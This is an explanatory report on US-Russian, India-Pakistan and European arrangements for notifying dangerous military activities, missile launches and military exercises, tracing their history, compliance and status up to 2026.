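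The chiefs of the two armed forces signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and it entered into force on 1 January 1990. According to CISAC's *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, military officers had never before led such negotiations. The text (United Nations, *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities*, 1990) covers four activities.

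| Activity | Main duties | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the other side's territory by accident or in an emergency | Keep trying to make contact, take account of instructions, then leave or go to a designated place | Conduct, with an alert about an unplanned event |
| Using a laser that could injure people or damage equipment | Try to notify the other side's personnel first, and stop if the laser could in fact harm them | Advance notice and conduct |
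| Operating in an agreed "special caution area" | Stay in contact and avoid hampering the other side in harmful ways | Conduct |
| Interfering with command networks | Stop the interference on finding that one's own forces are causing it | Conduct, with an optional alert from the side affected |

Only the laser rule requires advance notice of a planned military activity, and the requirement is weak. Personnel who intend to use a dangerous laser near the other side "shall attempt to notify" them, but the agreement sets no lead time. They send the warning by radio or signal to the people nearby, rather than through a notice between governments.

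The rules on border entry mostly cover what happens when a crew crosses a border by mistake. The crew is entitled to contact its embassy and receive help with repairs, even if nobody knew it was coming. The agreement sets radio frequencies in advance to make contact possible, and lists signals and phrases for crews who cannot understand each other.

A special caution area exists only where both sides agree to create one. The Los Angeles Times article *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* gives the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war as an example of what officials had in mind. Either side can end the arrangement by giving notice of the date and time it will end, but this notice does not announce any military activity.

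The provision on command networks covers anything that hampers or interrupts the signals through which a side controls its forces. A commander who suddenly loses contact with headquarters might suspect that an attack is starting. Under the agreement, the affected forces may, but need not, tell the other side that they think it is responsible. If the other side finds that it is causing the interference, it must quickly stop.

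Information about incidents goes through the defence attachés, much as under the 1972 agreement, and a Joint Military Commission is supposed to meet every year. Soviet and American officials told reporters that the later agreement covered only unintentional acts by their armed forces and was not meant to prevent cases such as the Soviet destruction of a South Korean airliner in 1983.

### How the two agreements stand in 2026

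Both agreements appear to remain in force between the United States and Russia. The 1972 agreement renews every three years unless one party gives notice that it will withdraw, and the latest renewal was due in May 2026. Alberque and colleagues wrote that month that it had survived to the present. They suggest that it has lasted because the navies negotiated it and run it themselves, which protects it somewhat from politics. There is less evidence that the 1989 agreement is still in force. It continues until six months after one party gives written notice to end it, and the U.S. Navy's *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea* (2021), an instruction on carrying out both agreements, is still listed as active.

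It is less certain that the two sides still hold the meetings. The last review with a clear public record took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The pandemic had prevented the 2020 meeting, though Alberque and colleagues list only 1994, 2004 and 2014 as years without one. In its message about underreporting, sent two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the U.S. Navy still told commands to prepare evidence for the annual consultations.

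*US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (gCaptain, 2026) reports that high-level communication between the US and Russian militaries stopped in autumn 2021, and that the two sides agreed in Abu Dhabi on 5 February 2026 to restore it. That channel is separate from the naval reviews, so the agreement does not show that the reviews have resumed.

Other governments still use the 1972 model. The United States and China have their own rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) says the two militaries reviewed these rules in Shanghai in November. Norway has had an incidents-at-sea agreement with Moscow since 1990, and it planned consultations with Russia before the end of 2026, according to Ведомости's *Норвегия намерена обсудить с Россией безопасность на море* (2026).

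Denmark has no such agreement. In October, the Russian embassy in Copenhagen complained that the Danish government had refused to discuss one (Карташов, 2026, *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море*). A month earlier, a Russian corvette in the Baltic had fired two red signal flares towards a Danish air force helicopter. The American agreement has no specific rule against this, but Raynova notes that most later agreements forbid ships from launching signal rockets towards the other side's aircraft.

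## Notice of missile launches

Warnings to mariners show where something dangerous will fall, but early-warning crews need to know whether a missile they detect is a test. The Accident Measures Agreement of 1971 covers only launches that leave one party's territory towards the other, so many tests went unannounced. Moscow did not have to announce a test from European Russia to the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast, because the missile never left Soviet territory. American satellites could still detect it as it rose, but the officers watching could not know at once where it would land.

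### From some launches to all of them

The SALT II treaty of 1979, which limited both sides' long-range nuclear weapons, would have closed part of this gap. According to the short history of launch notices in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet*, each side would have had to announce any launch of several intercontinental missiles, and any single launch due to leave its own territory. Single tests inside the country and launches from submarines would have been exempt. The treaty never took effect, because President Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

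In November 1982 President Reagan proposed that both governments announce every test of an intercontinental, submarine-launched or land-based intermediate-range missile, whatever its direction. Alberque and colleagues recount that the Soviet side refused to consider such measures outside a complete arms treaty. The same objection had blocked notice of troop movements in 1962. The talks stopped in December 1983, during a crisis over intermediate-range missiles.

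The two governments set up an office to carry the notices before they agreed to require them. In November 1983 a working group in the US Congress proposed "crisis control centres" in both capitals, which would handle routine treaty notices as well as urgent messages. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in 1985 to study the idea. In September 1987 their governments agreed to establish the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed by translators and technical experts. The centres later took on the notices that most other arms agreements require, so their staff get regular practice at exchanging messages outside a crisis.

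By spring 1988 both sides had written very similar launch notice clauses into the joint draft of START, a much larger treaty on cutting long-range weapons. According to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the Americans proposed in mid-May to take the clause out of START and agree on it immediately, and their negotiator handed over a draft. On 29 May the Soviets accepted the idea and replied with a draft much like it. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement on 31 May at a summit in Moscow, three years before START was completed.

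### What the 1988 agreement requires

The agreement has six short articles. Each party must notify the other of the "planned date, launch area, and area of impact" of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at least 24 hours in advance. The requirement applies regardless of the flight's direction or length.

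A notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. If the sender cancels the launch, or postpones it within those four days, no further message is necessary.

For a launch from land, the sender gives the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean. A quarter of the Pacific is larger than Africa, so the notice does not help anyone find the submarine. The sender must also give coordinates for the area where the warheads will fall, either as the corners of a zone or as a circle with a stated radius. It may make this area as large as it likes, and a larger area reveals less about the missile's accuracy.

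The agreement does not require the sender to name the missile, give the hour of launch or confirm afterwards that the launch took place. It does not provide for inspections or require an annual meeting. It has no end date, but either party can leave with 12 months' written notice.

START, signed in 1991, extended notice to tests in which one of these missiles carried an object into the upper atmosphere or space. It also gave each side access to the other's telemetry, the measurements such as speed and acceleration that a missile broadcasts during a test, so each notice had to state the radio frequencies in use and whether the sender would encrypt the signal. These rules lapsed in December 2009.

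### From the test range to the warning officers

Suppose the US Air Force plans to test an unarmed missile on 10 June, firing it from California to a target area in the Marshall Islands. The range's planners give the American centre the date, the launch area and the coordinates of the impact area. They separately arrange the usual warnings to ships and aircraft.

The American centre sends its notice over the dedicated link by 9 June. Staff at the Russian centre in Moscow translate it and pass it to the military, and it should then reach the officers on duty in the early-warning system. When their sensors detect a launch from California, the officers can check its place, date and direction against the notice.

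If bad weather delays the test until 12 June, the original notice still covers it. A launch on 14 June would need a new notice, because the four-day window ends on the 13th. The Air Force may also cancel the test without telling the Russian officers. This does little harm, because they would only spend four days expecting a launch that doesn't happen.

The agreement governs only the exchange of notices between the two centres. Each government decides how to get a notice from its own centre to the people who watch for missiles, and the sender cannot see whether it reaches them.

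### The Norwegian rocket as a failure of delivery

Norway's notice of its research rocket launch in January 1995 got lost somewhere inside the Russian state. The 1988 agreement did not apply, because Norway is not a party and the rocket was not a weapon, so Norway could not send the notice over the direct link between Washington and Moscow. The Norwegian foreign ministry instead wrote to the embassies in Oslo and asked them to inform their national authorities. The information then had to pass from the Russian embassy to Moscow, to the armed forces and finally to the crew on duty at a radar station. The letter told the embassies that they need not reply, so Norway had no way to discover that the notice had not got through.

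The letter was also poorly suited to a radar crew. It announced three rockets, which could launch on any morning in a 27-day period, depending on scientific conditions. It gave impact areas for the benefit of ships. It described the Black Brant XII as a four-stage rocket, but did not give the planned height, which the Nuclear Museum puts at 1,500 kilometres, or mention that the rocket might look like a missile.

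Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected an object whose altitude and distance closely matched those of an American Trident II missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Even a single Trident could matter because the Russian military feared that a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would blind its radars just before a larger attack, as the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda explained in 2014.

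*The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) collects that explanation and many other Western and Russian accounts, which differ on how far the alarm travelled. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, believes senior officers told Yeltsin he had to launch. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, says the alert reached the briefcase but not the crews at the missile bases. Pavel Podvig thinks the alert probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning forces. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10.

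The Kremlin and Russia's early-warning forces both had reasons to exaggerate. The newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that the Kremlin wanted to remind the West of its nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was making its army look weak. Izvestia reported in 1997 that the early-warning forces were resisting a merger with the missile forces and welcomed a chance to show their value. The first reports from Moscow were also unreliable. According to the Oslo Nuclear Project, Norwegian authorities were shocked to hear Russian media allege that the military had shot a missile down.

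Yeltsin's statement is the main evidence that the alarm reached the top, and he had something to gain from making it. Podvig relies on his knowledge of the system and on conversations with insiders. His version seems more likely, though his evidence is hardly proof. Whoever is right about the briefcase, the notice did not reach the radar crew, since no account describes them as expecting this rocket.

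Norway could have made a modest fix by asking for an acknowledgement, or by sending a second message a day before the launch to an office that the early-warning forces listened to. The United States and Russia attempted a much more ambitious fix.

### Why the joint warning centre never opened

In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Clinton agreed that their countries would continuously share information on the missile and space launches that their warning systems detected. A June 2000 memorandum provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work around the clock, with 62 more Russians in support. The centre would start with the two countries' own long-range missiles and add shorter-range ones in stages, and it would also cover launches by other countries. With such a centre, a Russian officer puzzled by a rocket off Norway could have asked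 an American colleague in the building what the US satellites showed, even if the letter had not reached him.

A second memorandum, in December 2000, set up a Pre- and Post-Launch Notification System. It covered space launches and any ballistic missile whose range and peak altitude both exceeded 500 kilometres. The notifying country would give notice between 24 hours and 30 days before a four-day launch period, then confirm the launch no more than 48 hours afterwards.

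Neither scheme operated. Alberque and colleagues trace the first delay to 2001, when the new George W. Bush administration put missile defence ahead of joint risk reduction. The two governments also quarrelled over money, taxes and liability for accidents. In 2005 they reached an understanding that American officials hoped would settle these disputes, but lawyers were still working on the details in 2008. By then the Russian government had given the centre's site to another project, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*. Russian officials had also told the magazine that they would not proceed while the United States planned to put anti-missile systems in Poland and the Czech Republic. American officials said that Russia had never told them of this condition. The Obama administration tried again, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated the treaty on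 intermediate-range missiles.

The tax and liability disputes followed from the design. A building in Moscow with American staff needs a site, a budget and legal protection, and a reluctant government can delay any of these. Sharing live data is also a bigger concession than announcing a test, because it shows a rival what one's sensors can and can't detect. Missile defence was the deeper problem. Russia had promoted openness about missiles partly to weaken American interest in defences against them, and it had little reason to follow through once Washington was building those defences anyway. Meanwhile the two governments kept exchanging notices under the 1988 agreement, which needed no new building and didn't depend on any other deal.

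### The Hague Code of Conduct

A group of states that restrict missile exports drafted the Hague Code of Conduct to try to make launch notices a worldwide practice, and 93 states adopted it in November 2002. Qatar became the 145th subscriber in March 2024 (*Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code*, nonproliferation.eu, 2026). China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria have not subscribed. The Code is politically binding. Subscribers promise restraint, but the Code does not limit how many missiles they may own or test.

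Once a year, each subscriber reports its policy on ballistic missiles and space rockets, its test sites, and the number and general class of the missiles and rockets it launched in the previous year. Before a launch, it should notify the other subscribers of the general class of missile or rocket, the planned launch period, the launch area and the planned direction. Subscribers post the annual reports and launch notices on a confidential website that Austria runs.

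Notices under the Code cover space launches, which the 1988 agreement does not, but the Code's rules are looser. nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) points out that the Code sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define the missiles and rockets it covers. A government could therefore announce a test an hour ahead, or leave out its shorter-range missiles, and still claim to have followed the Code.

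The two countries with the most missiles complied with it poorly at first. Russia began sending launch notices in 2004, but the United States sent none because it had decided to base its notices on the new system with Russia, which never started. Russia suspended its own notices on 1 January 2008. It complained that some subscribers were not sending any, and that the others had refused to make reporting more optional, a change it said would attract countries such as China and India. France, Japan, Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom had sent notices, and two foreign officials expected the countries that sent them to continue.

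In 2010 the United States agreed to announce most of its launches, partly to persuade Russia to resume announcing its own, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. By then the United States had given no launch notices under the Code for more than seven years, because of a data centre that most of the Code's subscribers were not involved in.

Experts disagree about compliance since then. Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022), in *The HCoC at Twenty*, call the record of states with missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory", but they wrote for an EU-funded project that supports the Code, so their praise calls for some caution. They also report that the share of subscribers filing annual declarations rose from about a third in 2005 to more than two thirds a few years later. Much of that increase came from states with no missiles, after the Code introduced a simplified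 form for those with nothing to declare. Alberque and colleagues call compliance patchy, though most of their evidence is from before 2011, and they acknowledge that open sources cannot show whether Russia and the United States comply today. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the notices are confidential.

Some subscribers want firmer rules. In August 2026, a month after China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific, the United States and 40 other governments called on other countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile and space launch. The Code they subscribe to sets no such deadline. The *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Norway's mission in Geneva, also lists what a notice should contain, in words very close to the Code's.

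### How India and Pakistan announce their tests

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In February 1999 they agreed in principle to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. India supplied a draft agreement in June 2004, and the two countries signed the agreement on 3 October 2005. Its first term was five years, and it renews automatically unless one side withdraws.

The lead time is longer than in the American and Russian agreement. Before testing any surface-to-surface ballistic missile from land or sea, each country must give at least 72 hours' notice of the start of a five-day launch period. The notice goes through the foreign ministries and the two High Commissions, as Commonwealth countries call their embassies in each other's capitals. The testing country must also warn ships and aircraft.

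Unlike most notification agreements, this one also restricts the tests themselves. Neither country may launch or fly a missile within 40 kilometres of the international border or the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and the missile must land at least 75 kilometres from both. The two countries share a long land border and would have very little warning of a real attack. A test that stays well clear of the border is easier to recognise as a test, even if the notice never arrived.

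Alberque and colleagues identify several gaps in the agreement. It omits cruise missiles, anti-aircraft missiles, anti-satellite weapons and missiles fired from a submerged submarine. It also allows several launches in one period, so an attacker could in principle hide a first strike among announced tests. Officials in both capitals told the researchers that the other side had failed to announce some tests.

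The most serious missile incident between the two countries in recent years occurred on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. Alberque and colleagues mention the case while discussing poor compliance, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and no government can give three days' notice of an accident. Pakistan needed an incident alert, but India did not use its hotlines to send one and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later, at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate.

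### Launch notices after New START

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited their long-range nuclear weapons and required them to exchange data on those forces twice a year. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying, and in February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation (*United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*). The United States then stopped sending its twice-yearly data. A senior Russian diplomat responded that Russia would still announce its missile tests (Hypefresh, *Russia Will Continue to Give the US Advance Notice*).

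Russia could stop New START's data exchanges and keep sending launch notices because the notices are covered by a separate agreement from 1988. The Russian foreign ministry said in October 2023 that the notices were continuing. In April 2025 the State Department described the agreement as in force "independent of New START".

Russia also notified the United States in November 2024 before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (EEAS, 2026) describes the Oreshnik as a medium-range missile. If that is right, the 1988 agreement did not require Russia to announce the launch. Russia presumably did so because American satellites would detect a large missile rising, and the United States might not know where it was going. The notice reduced the risk of a misunderstanding with the United States during an attack on Ukraine.

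The duty to send launch notices is older than New START and did not end when that treaty expired on 5 February 2026. On the day of expiry, a Russian military analyst, Igor Korotchenko, described the notices as a practice under New START and urged Russia and the United States to keep exchanging them, according to TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits on the number of missiles and warheads as long as the United States did, according to Reuters' *Russia says it won’t breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026).

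The notices have probably continued since then, though neither government publishes them. Alberque and colleagues, writing three months after the expiry, inferred this because neither side had accused the other of missing one. That is weak evidence, since a government might have reasons to keep a missed notice quiet. The Russian foreign ministry gave better evidence in August 2026, when it responded to the 41 governments' appeal. According to Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России* (2026), the ministry dismissed the appeal as muddled and unrealistic, and said it was not addressed to Russia, which already belongs to the Hague Code and to bilateral arrangements for exchanging notices. The Hague Code project's page from the same month also describes Russia and the United States as fulfilling the 1988 agreement.

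### Whether narrow agreements last longer

The main cases fit the finding of Alberque and colleagues that modest agreements between two states outlast broad, intrusive ones.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Minimum lead time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1988 | Every intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | 24 hours | No reported disruption |
| United States and Russia, 2000 (two memoranda) | Most ballistic missiles, space launches, live warning data and confirmation after launch | 24 hours | Never operated |
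| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets, without firm definitions | None | Still in use, with long gaps by Russia and the United States |
| India and Pakistan, 2005 | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, with some exceptions | 72 hours | Still in use, with complaints of missed notices |

Russia and China have had their own launch notification agreement since 2009, which is also narrow and still operates. In *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles*, Brockmann found that all four prelaunch notification agreements remained operational in 2023, while the war in Ukraine hampered the work of the Hague Code.

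This is a small sample. The two memoranda of 2000 are evidence that an intrusive system is hard to start, but not of how long one would last. They are also not independent cases, because they were parts of a single project and the same dispute over missile defence blocked both. A better test is the Cooperative Airspace Initiative, through which NATO and Russia shared live data on air traffic to detect hijacked aircraft. It began operating in 2011, but NATO and Russia abandoned it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. The 1988 agreement remained in force after the annexation.

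START is hard to square with the theory that the 1988 agreement has lasted because it is modest. START was far more intrusive, since each side had to let the other read its telemetry, yet its rules on launch notices and telemetry lasted until 2009. They ended because the treaty expired, not because of a dispute over missile tests. New START also had an expiry date. The 1988 agreement has lasted partly because it has no expiry date and stays in force unless one government gives a year's notice of withdrawal.

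"Narrow" can also mean several things. The 1988 agreement requires few details, but it covers more launches than the 1971 agreement or SALT II did. The wider coverage did not weaken it and may have helped, because a duty to announce every launch leaves less to argue about than one that depends on where a missile is heading. The Hague Code has many members, vague terms and little power to make anyone comply, yet it has lasted 24 years.

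The cases better support the more limited claim that launch notices have lasted where they took little effort, revealed little and did not depend on agreement about anything else. The Americans and Soviets met the last condition in May 1988 by taking their notification clause out of START. In 2000 the Americans and Russians tied launch notices to a shared building and, in effect, to missile defence, and the Americans then held back their notices under the Hague Code pending the outcome.

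## Notice of military exercises

European governments ask far more of each other before a large military exercise than the United States and Russia do before a missile launch. The host is supposed to send dozens of states a detailed description six weeks ahead, invite foreign officers to watch, and admit inspectors if another state doubts the description. Governments tightened these rules repeatedly between 1975 and 1992, but Russia stopped following them in 2022.

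### From Helsinki to Vienna

The first duty to announce exercises came from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the forerunner of the OSCE. The Soviet Union had wanted such a conference since the 1950s, to legitimize Europe's post-war borders, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 halted the discussions. Finland revived the idea in 1969 (Graef 2025, *From crisis to strategy*). In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed that NATO would support the conference and, in return, Moscow would join talks on reducing conventional forces in Central Europe.

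On 1 August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, promising 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, the commitment was political and reached only 250 kilometres into Soviet territory. The Soviet army could therefore hold an exercise of any size around Moscow without giving notice. The Final Act merely encouraged governments to announce smaller manoeuvres and invite observers, and it gave no state the right to verify compliance.

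A follow-up meeting opened in Madrid in November 1980 and nearly failed because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and then martial law in Poland. Graef credits neutral states with saving it through a compromise that paired new security talks with stronger human rights commitments. The meeting ended in September 1983 with a mandate for a conference in Stockholm. Any measures the conference adopted had to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and had to apply as far east as the Ural Mountains.

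The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984. Within a week NATO proposed 45 days' notice, annual forecasts, compulsory observers and on-site inspection. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, and the two sides spent eighteen months arguing about the conference's purpose. An agreement became likely only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union showed that it would accept inspectors. The mandate required the conference to end on 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening to meet the deadline formally, and adopted the text three days later.

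The Stockholm Document doubled the lead time to 42 days and roughly halved the threshold, to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The threshold for amphibious landings and parachute drops was 3,000 troops. The document also covered troops who gathered in one place without exercising, which closed a gap, since an army can mass near a border without holding manoeuvres.

The document also restricted the largest exercises. Governments could not hold one with more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed it by 15 November of the year before. They had to forecast any exercise with more than 75,000 troops two years ahead. A government that decided to hold an exercise with 80,000 troops the next month would violate the agreement even if it notified all the others.

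The largest concession was to allow inspections. Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand one. The receiving state could dispute the reasons but could not delay the inspection by doing so. It did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same state, and it could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites.

The first Vienna Document followed in 1990, and governments reissued it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) gives the current thresholds.

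| Document | Lead time | Threshold for notice | Threshold for observers | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | 21 days | More than 25,000 troops | None; invitations voluntary | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 17,000 troops | Up to three a year |
| Vienna, 2011 | 42 days | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Up to three a year, plus visits to check data on forces |

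The thresholds have not changed since 1992, although Europe's armies have shrunk a great deal. Exercises of 9,000 troops are rarer in smaller armies, so more training falls below the threshold. OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* reported that governments were considering about eighteen proposals for further changes, including lower thresholds and more inspections. Since 2012 the rules have encouraged states to announce their most significant exercises voluntarily when these fall below the thresholds. The rules still mostly exclude ships and aircraft unless they support troops on land or put them ashore.

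Russia and NATO members have both wanted to modernise the Vienna Document, but never at the same time. Before 2014 Russia made several proposals, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended a separate treaty that limited conventional forces. When NATO members became interested later in the decade, Russia withdrew its proposals. Germany and 33 co-sponsors submitted a package of proposals in 2019, but Russia rejected it outright, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025).

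### An exercise of 14,000 troops

Suppose a European country plans an exercise for 14,000 of its own and allied troops, from 10 to 20 June 2027. The Helsinki rules would not have required notice of it, and the Stockholm rules would have required notice but no observers. The Vienna Document 2011 requires both.

The host first lists the exercise in an annual calendar, which it sends to the other 56 OSCE states by 15 November 2026. The entry gives the purpose, the area, the expected number of troops and the period in which the exercise should begin.

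The formal notice is due by 29 April, 42 days before the start. The Stockholm Document set a form for such notices, and the Vienna Document keeps its general pattern. The host reports the troops from each country, the tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters, and the number of aircraft flights it expects. It also gives coordinates for the area and dates for each phase, including the recovery phase at the end, so other governments know when the troops should be gone.

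Because 14,000 troops exceeds the threshold of 13,000, the host must also invite observers. Under the Stockholm rules each state could send two, so 56 governments could in theory send 112 people. The host gives them a map, daily briefings and the chance to visit major units. It chooses the route and need not show them restricted sites, which limits what they can learn. But the Norwegian Armed Forces' *International Observers Follow Cold Response 2026* (2026) explains that observers in Norway commonly talk to soldiers they come across along the road.

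A neighbour that still suspects the real number of troops is nearer 25,000 can request an inspection of a particular area. Under the Stockholm timetable, the host must agree within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours to inspect the area by land, air or both, and their government sends a report to every participating state.

Four inspectors could hardly count 14,000 soldiers in two days, but they could spot a second division missing from the notice. The quota is a larger problem, because a host that three other states have already inspected that year can refuse a fourth. A government that expects trouble in autumn therefore has reason to fear that others will use up the inspections in spring.

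### Exercises without warning

Armies test their readiness by ordering units into the field without warning. Announcing such a test six weeks ahead would spoil it, so the Stockholm negotiators exempted these "snap" exercises from the 42-day rule, and the Vienna Document keeps the exemption. The host must still send a notice when the troops set out, but it only has to invite observers if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

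The exemption has a fair purpose, but it removes advance warning of the kind of movement that neighbours fear most. In spring 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine and in Crimea, which it had annexed in 2014. On 22 April its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, attended snap readiness exercises in Crimea and ordered the troops to start returning to their bases the next day. The Moscow Times' *Russia to Withdraw Troops From Ukraine Border, Crimea* (2021) quotes Shoigu calling the whole operation a "snap inspection". Ukraine counted more than 105,000 Russian troops that day. It later complained, in a statement circulated by the OSCE, that many of the soldiers and much of their equipment had stayed.

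The exemption could not have excused a single exercise of that size, because it waives only the lead time. The host must still give notice when the exercise starts and invite observers after three days. So Russia also needed to deny that it was holding one large exercise. Ukraine accused Russia of splitting large exercises into smaller ones to manipulate the Vienna Document.

### Splitting an exercise

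A state can avoid giving notice of a large exercise by splitting it into smaller ones, because the thresholds count only troops who take part in the same exercise under a single operational command. Three exercises of 8,000 troops under separate commands put 24,000 soldiers in the field, and none of the three requires notice. Satellites can show that the exercises take place side by side in the same week, but outsiders do not see the orders that would show whether one general directs them all. A developer could try to split an AI training run in a similar way.

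Most of the suspicion concerns Zapad ("West"), a large exercise that Russia usually holds every four years in its western regions and Belarus. According to the Kyiv Independent, Western observers conclude from the many drills held around the same time that Russia has split one big exercise to avoid the Vienna Document's requirements.

Russia accuses NATO of the same thing. *Statement by Mr. Oleg Bushuev* (Bushuev, 2025), a speech by a Russian delegate at the OSCE, claimed that exercises in Poland, Lithuania, Germany and Finland that September shared "a single underlying operational concept" and involved about 60,000 people. Even if this was true, the rules count exercises as one only if they share a command, so a shared concept is not enough. Russia can use the same argument to defend Zapad.

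### Numbers just below a threshold

A government can also avoid a duty by reporting slightly too few troops to trigger it. The Kyiv Independent puts the reported size of each Zapad exercise at between 12,000 and 13,000 troops, just below the threshold at which Russia or Belarus would have to invite observers. NATO has disputed the official figures. Pozirk's *US diplomat monitors Zapad-2025 drill in Minsk region* (2025) gives a total of about 200,000 for the 2021 exercise. The figures may differ because the lower one leaves out troops whom the organisers assigned to a separate exercise or who trained in another country.

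A planner who does not want observers can honestly limit an exercise to 12,900 troops, so a figure just below the threshold does not prove a lie. The evidence against Russia is that its official figures for successive Zapad exercises were lower than other governments' estimates.

A large gap between the troop figures given for an exercise can have an innocent cause. *Statement on Norwegian Exercise Cold Response 2026* (Herlyng, 2026) gives a total of about 25,000 participants for the March exercise, of whom only 11,850 were on land in Norway. The rest were at sea or in Finland. The land figure is high enough to require notice but too low to require observers, and Norway published both numbers. Bushuev complained that a Polish deputy defence minister had put the exercise Iron Defender at about 30,000 troops, while Poland reported about 8,000 to the OSCE. Different ways of counting might explain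 that gap too, but 8,000 is below the threshold for notice, and a government that publishes only the smaller figure leaves its rivals to guess why the two differ.

### The crisis procedure in 2021

The Vienna Document has a separate procedure for unannounced activity. A government can ask another to explain unusual and unscheduled activity by its forces outside their normal peacetime locations, if the activity is militarily significant. The other government has 48 hours to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first government can call a meeting between the two, which other interested states can attend, and then a joint meeting of two OSCE bodies with all participating states. The procedure does not depend on a troop count, so in principle a government cannot avoid it by splitting an exercise or declaring a low number of troops.

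The procedure had a poor record before 2021. In 2014 Ukraine used it to ask for OSCE personnel, but they were refused entry to Crimea. The Delegation of Belarus (2022) listed several uses in 1991, one in 1999 and three in 2008, and argued that the procedure had never helped and had often made matters worse. Belarus had an interest in that conclusion, since it was facing a request under the procedure itself, but it had also made one in 1999, when it asked several governments to explain NATO's war against Yugoslavia and some ignored the request.

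Ukraine sent its request about the Russian build-up on 7 April 2021. Russia replied that it saw no reason to use the procedure and did not attend the meeting that followed, which 39 states attended. At the later joint meeting, the British ambassador, Neil Bush, noted that a Russian delegate was present and asked Russia to answer the questions it had missed (*OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3*). Russia still maintained that it owed no explanation.

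Ordinary inspections worked better. Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* that Russia accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, which border Ukraine. According to TASS (2021), the Swiss team was due to inspect about 15,000 square kilometres from 19 to 21 May. By then the official withdrawal had been under way for nearly four weeks, so the inspectors were too late to see the build-up at its height. They could still check what remained, which mattered because Ukraine doubted that the troops had gone.

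Two weeks later, Russian inspectors visited Estonia during a national exercise and flew over part of the country, according to Joint Forces News' *Russian Arms Control Inspectors Visiting KEVADTORM 21* (2021). Russia was still using its rights under the document while refusing to explain what its own troops were doing.

### The crisis procedure before the invasion

In January 2022, as its forces again massed around Ukraine, Russia stopped accepting inspections, citing the pandemic. On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia for another explanation. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne reported that Russia's letter arrived after the 48-hour deadline, and that Ukraine rejected it because it was late and lacked substance.

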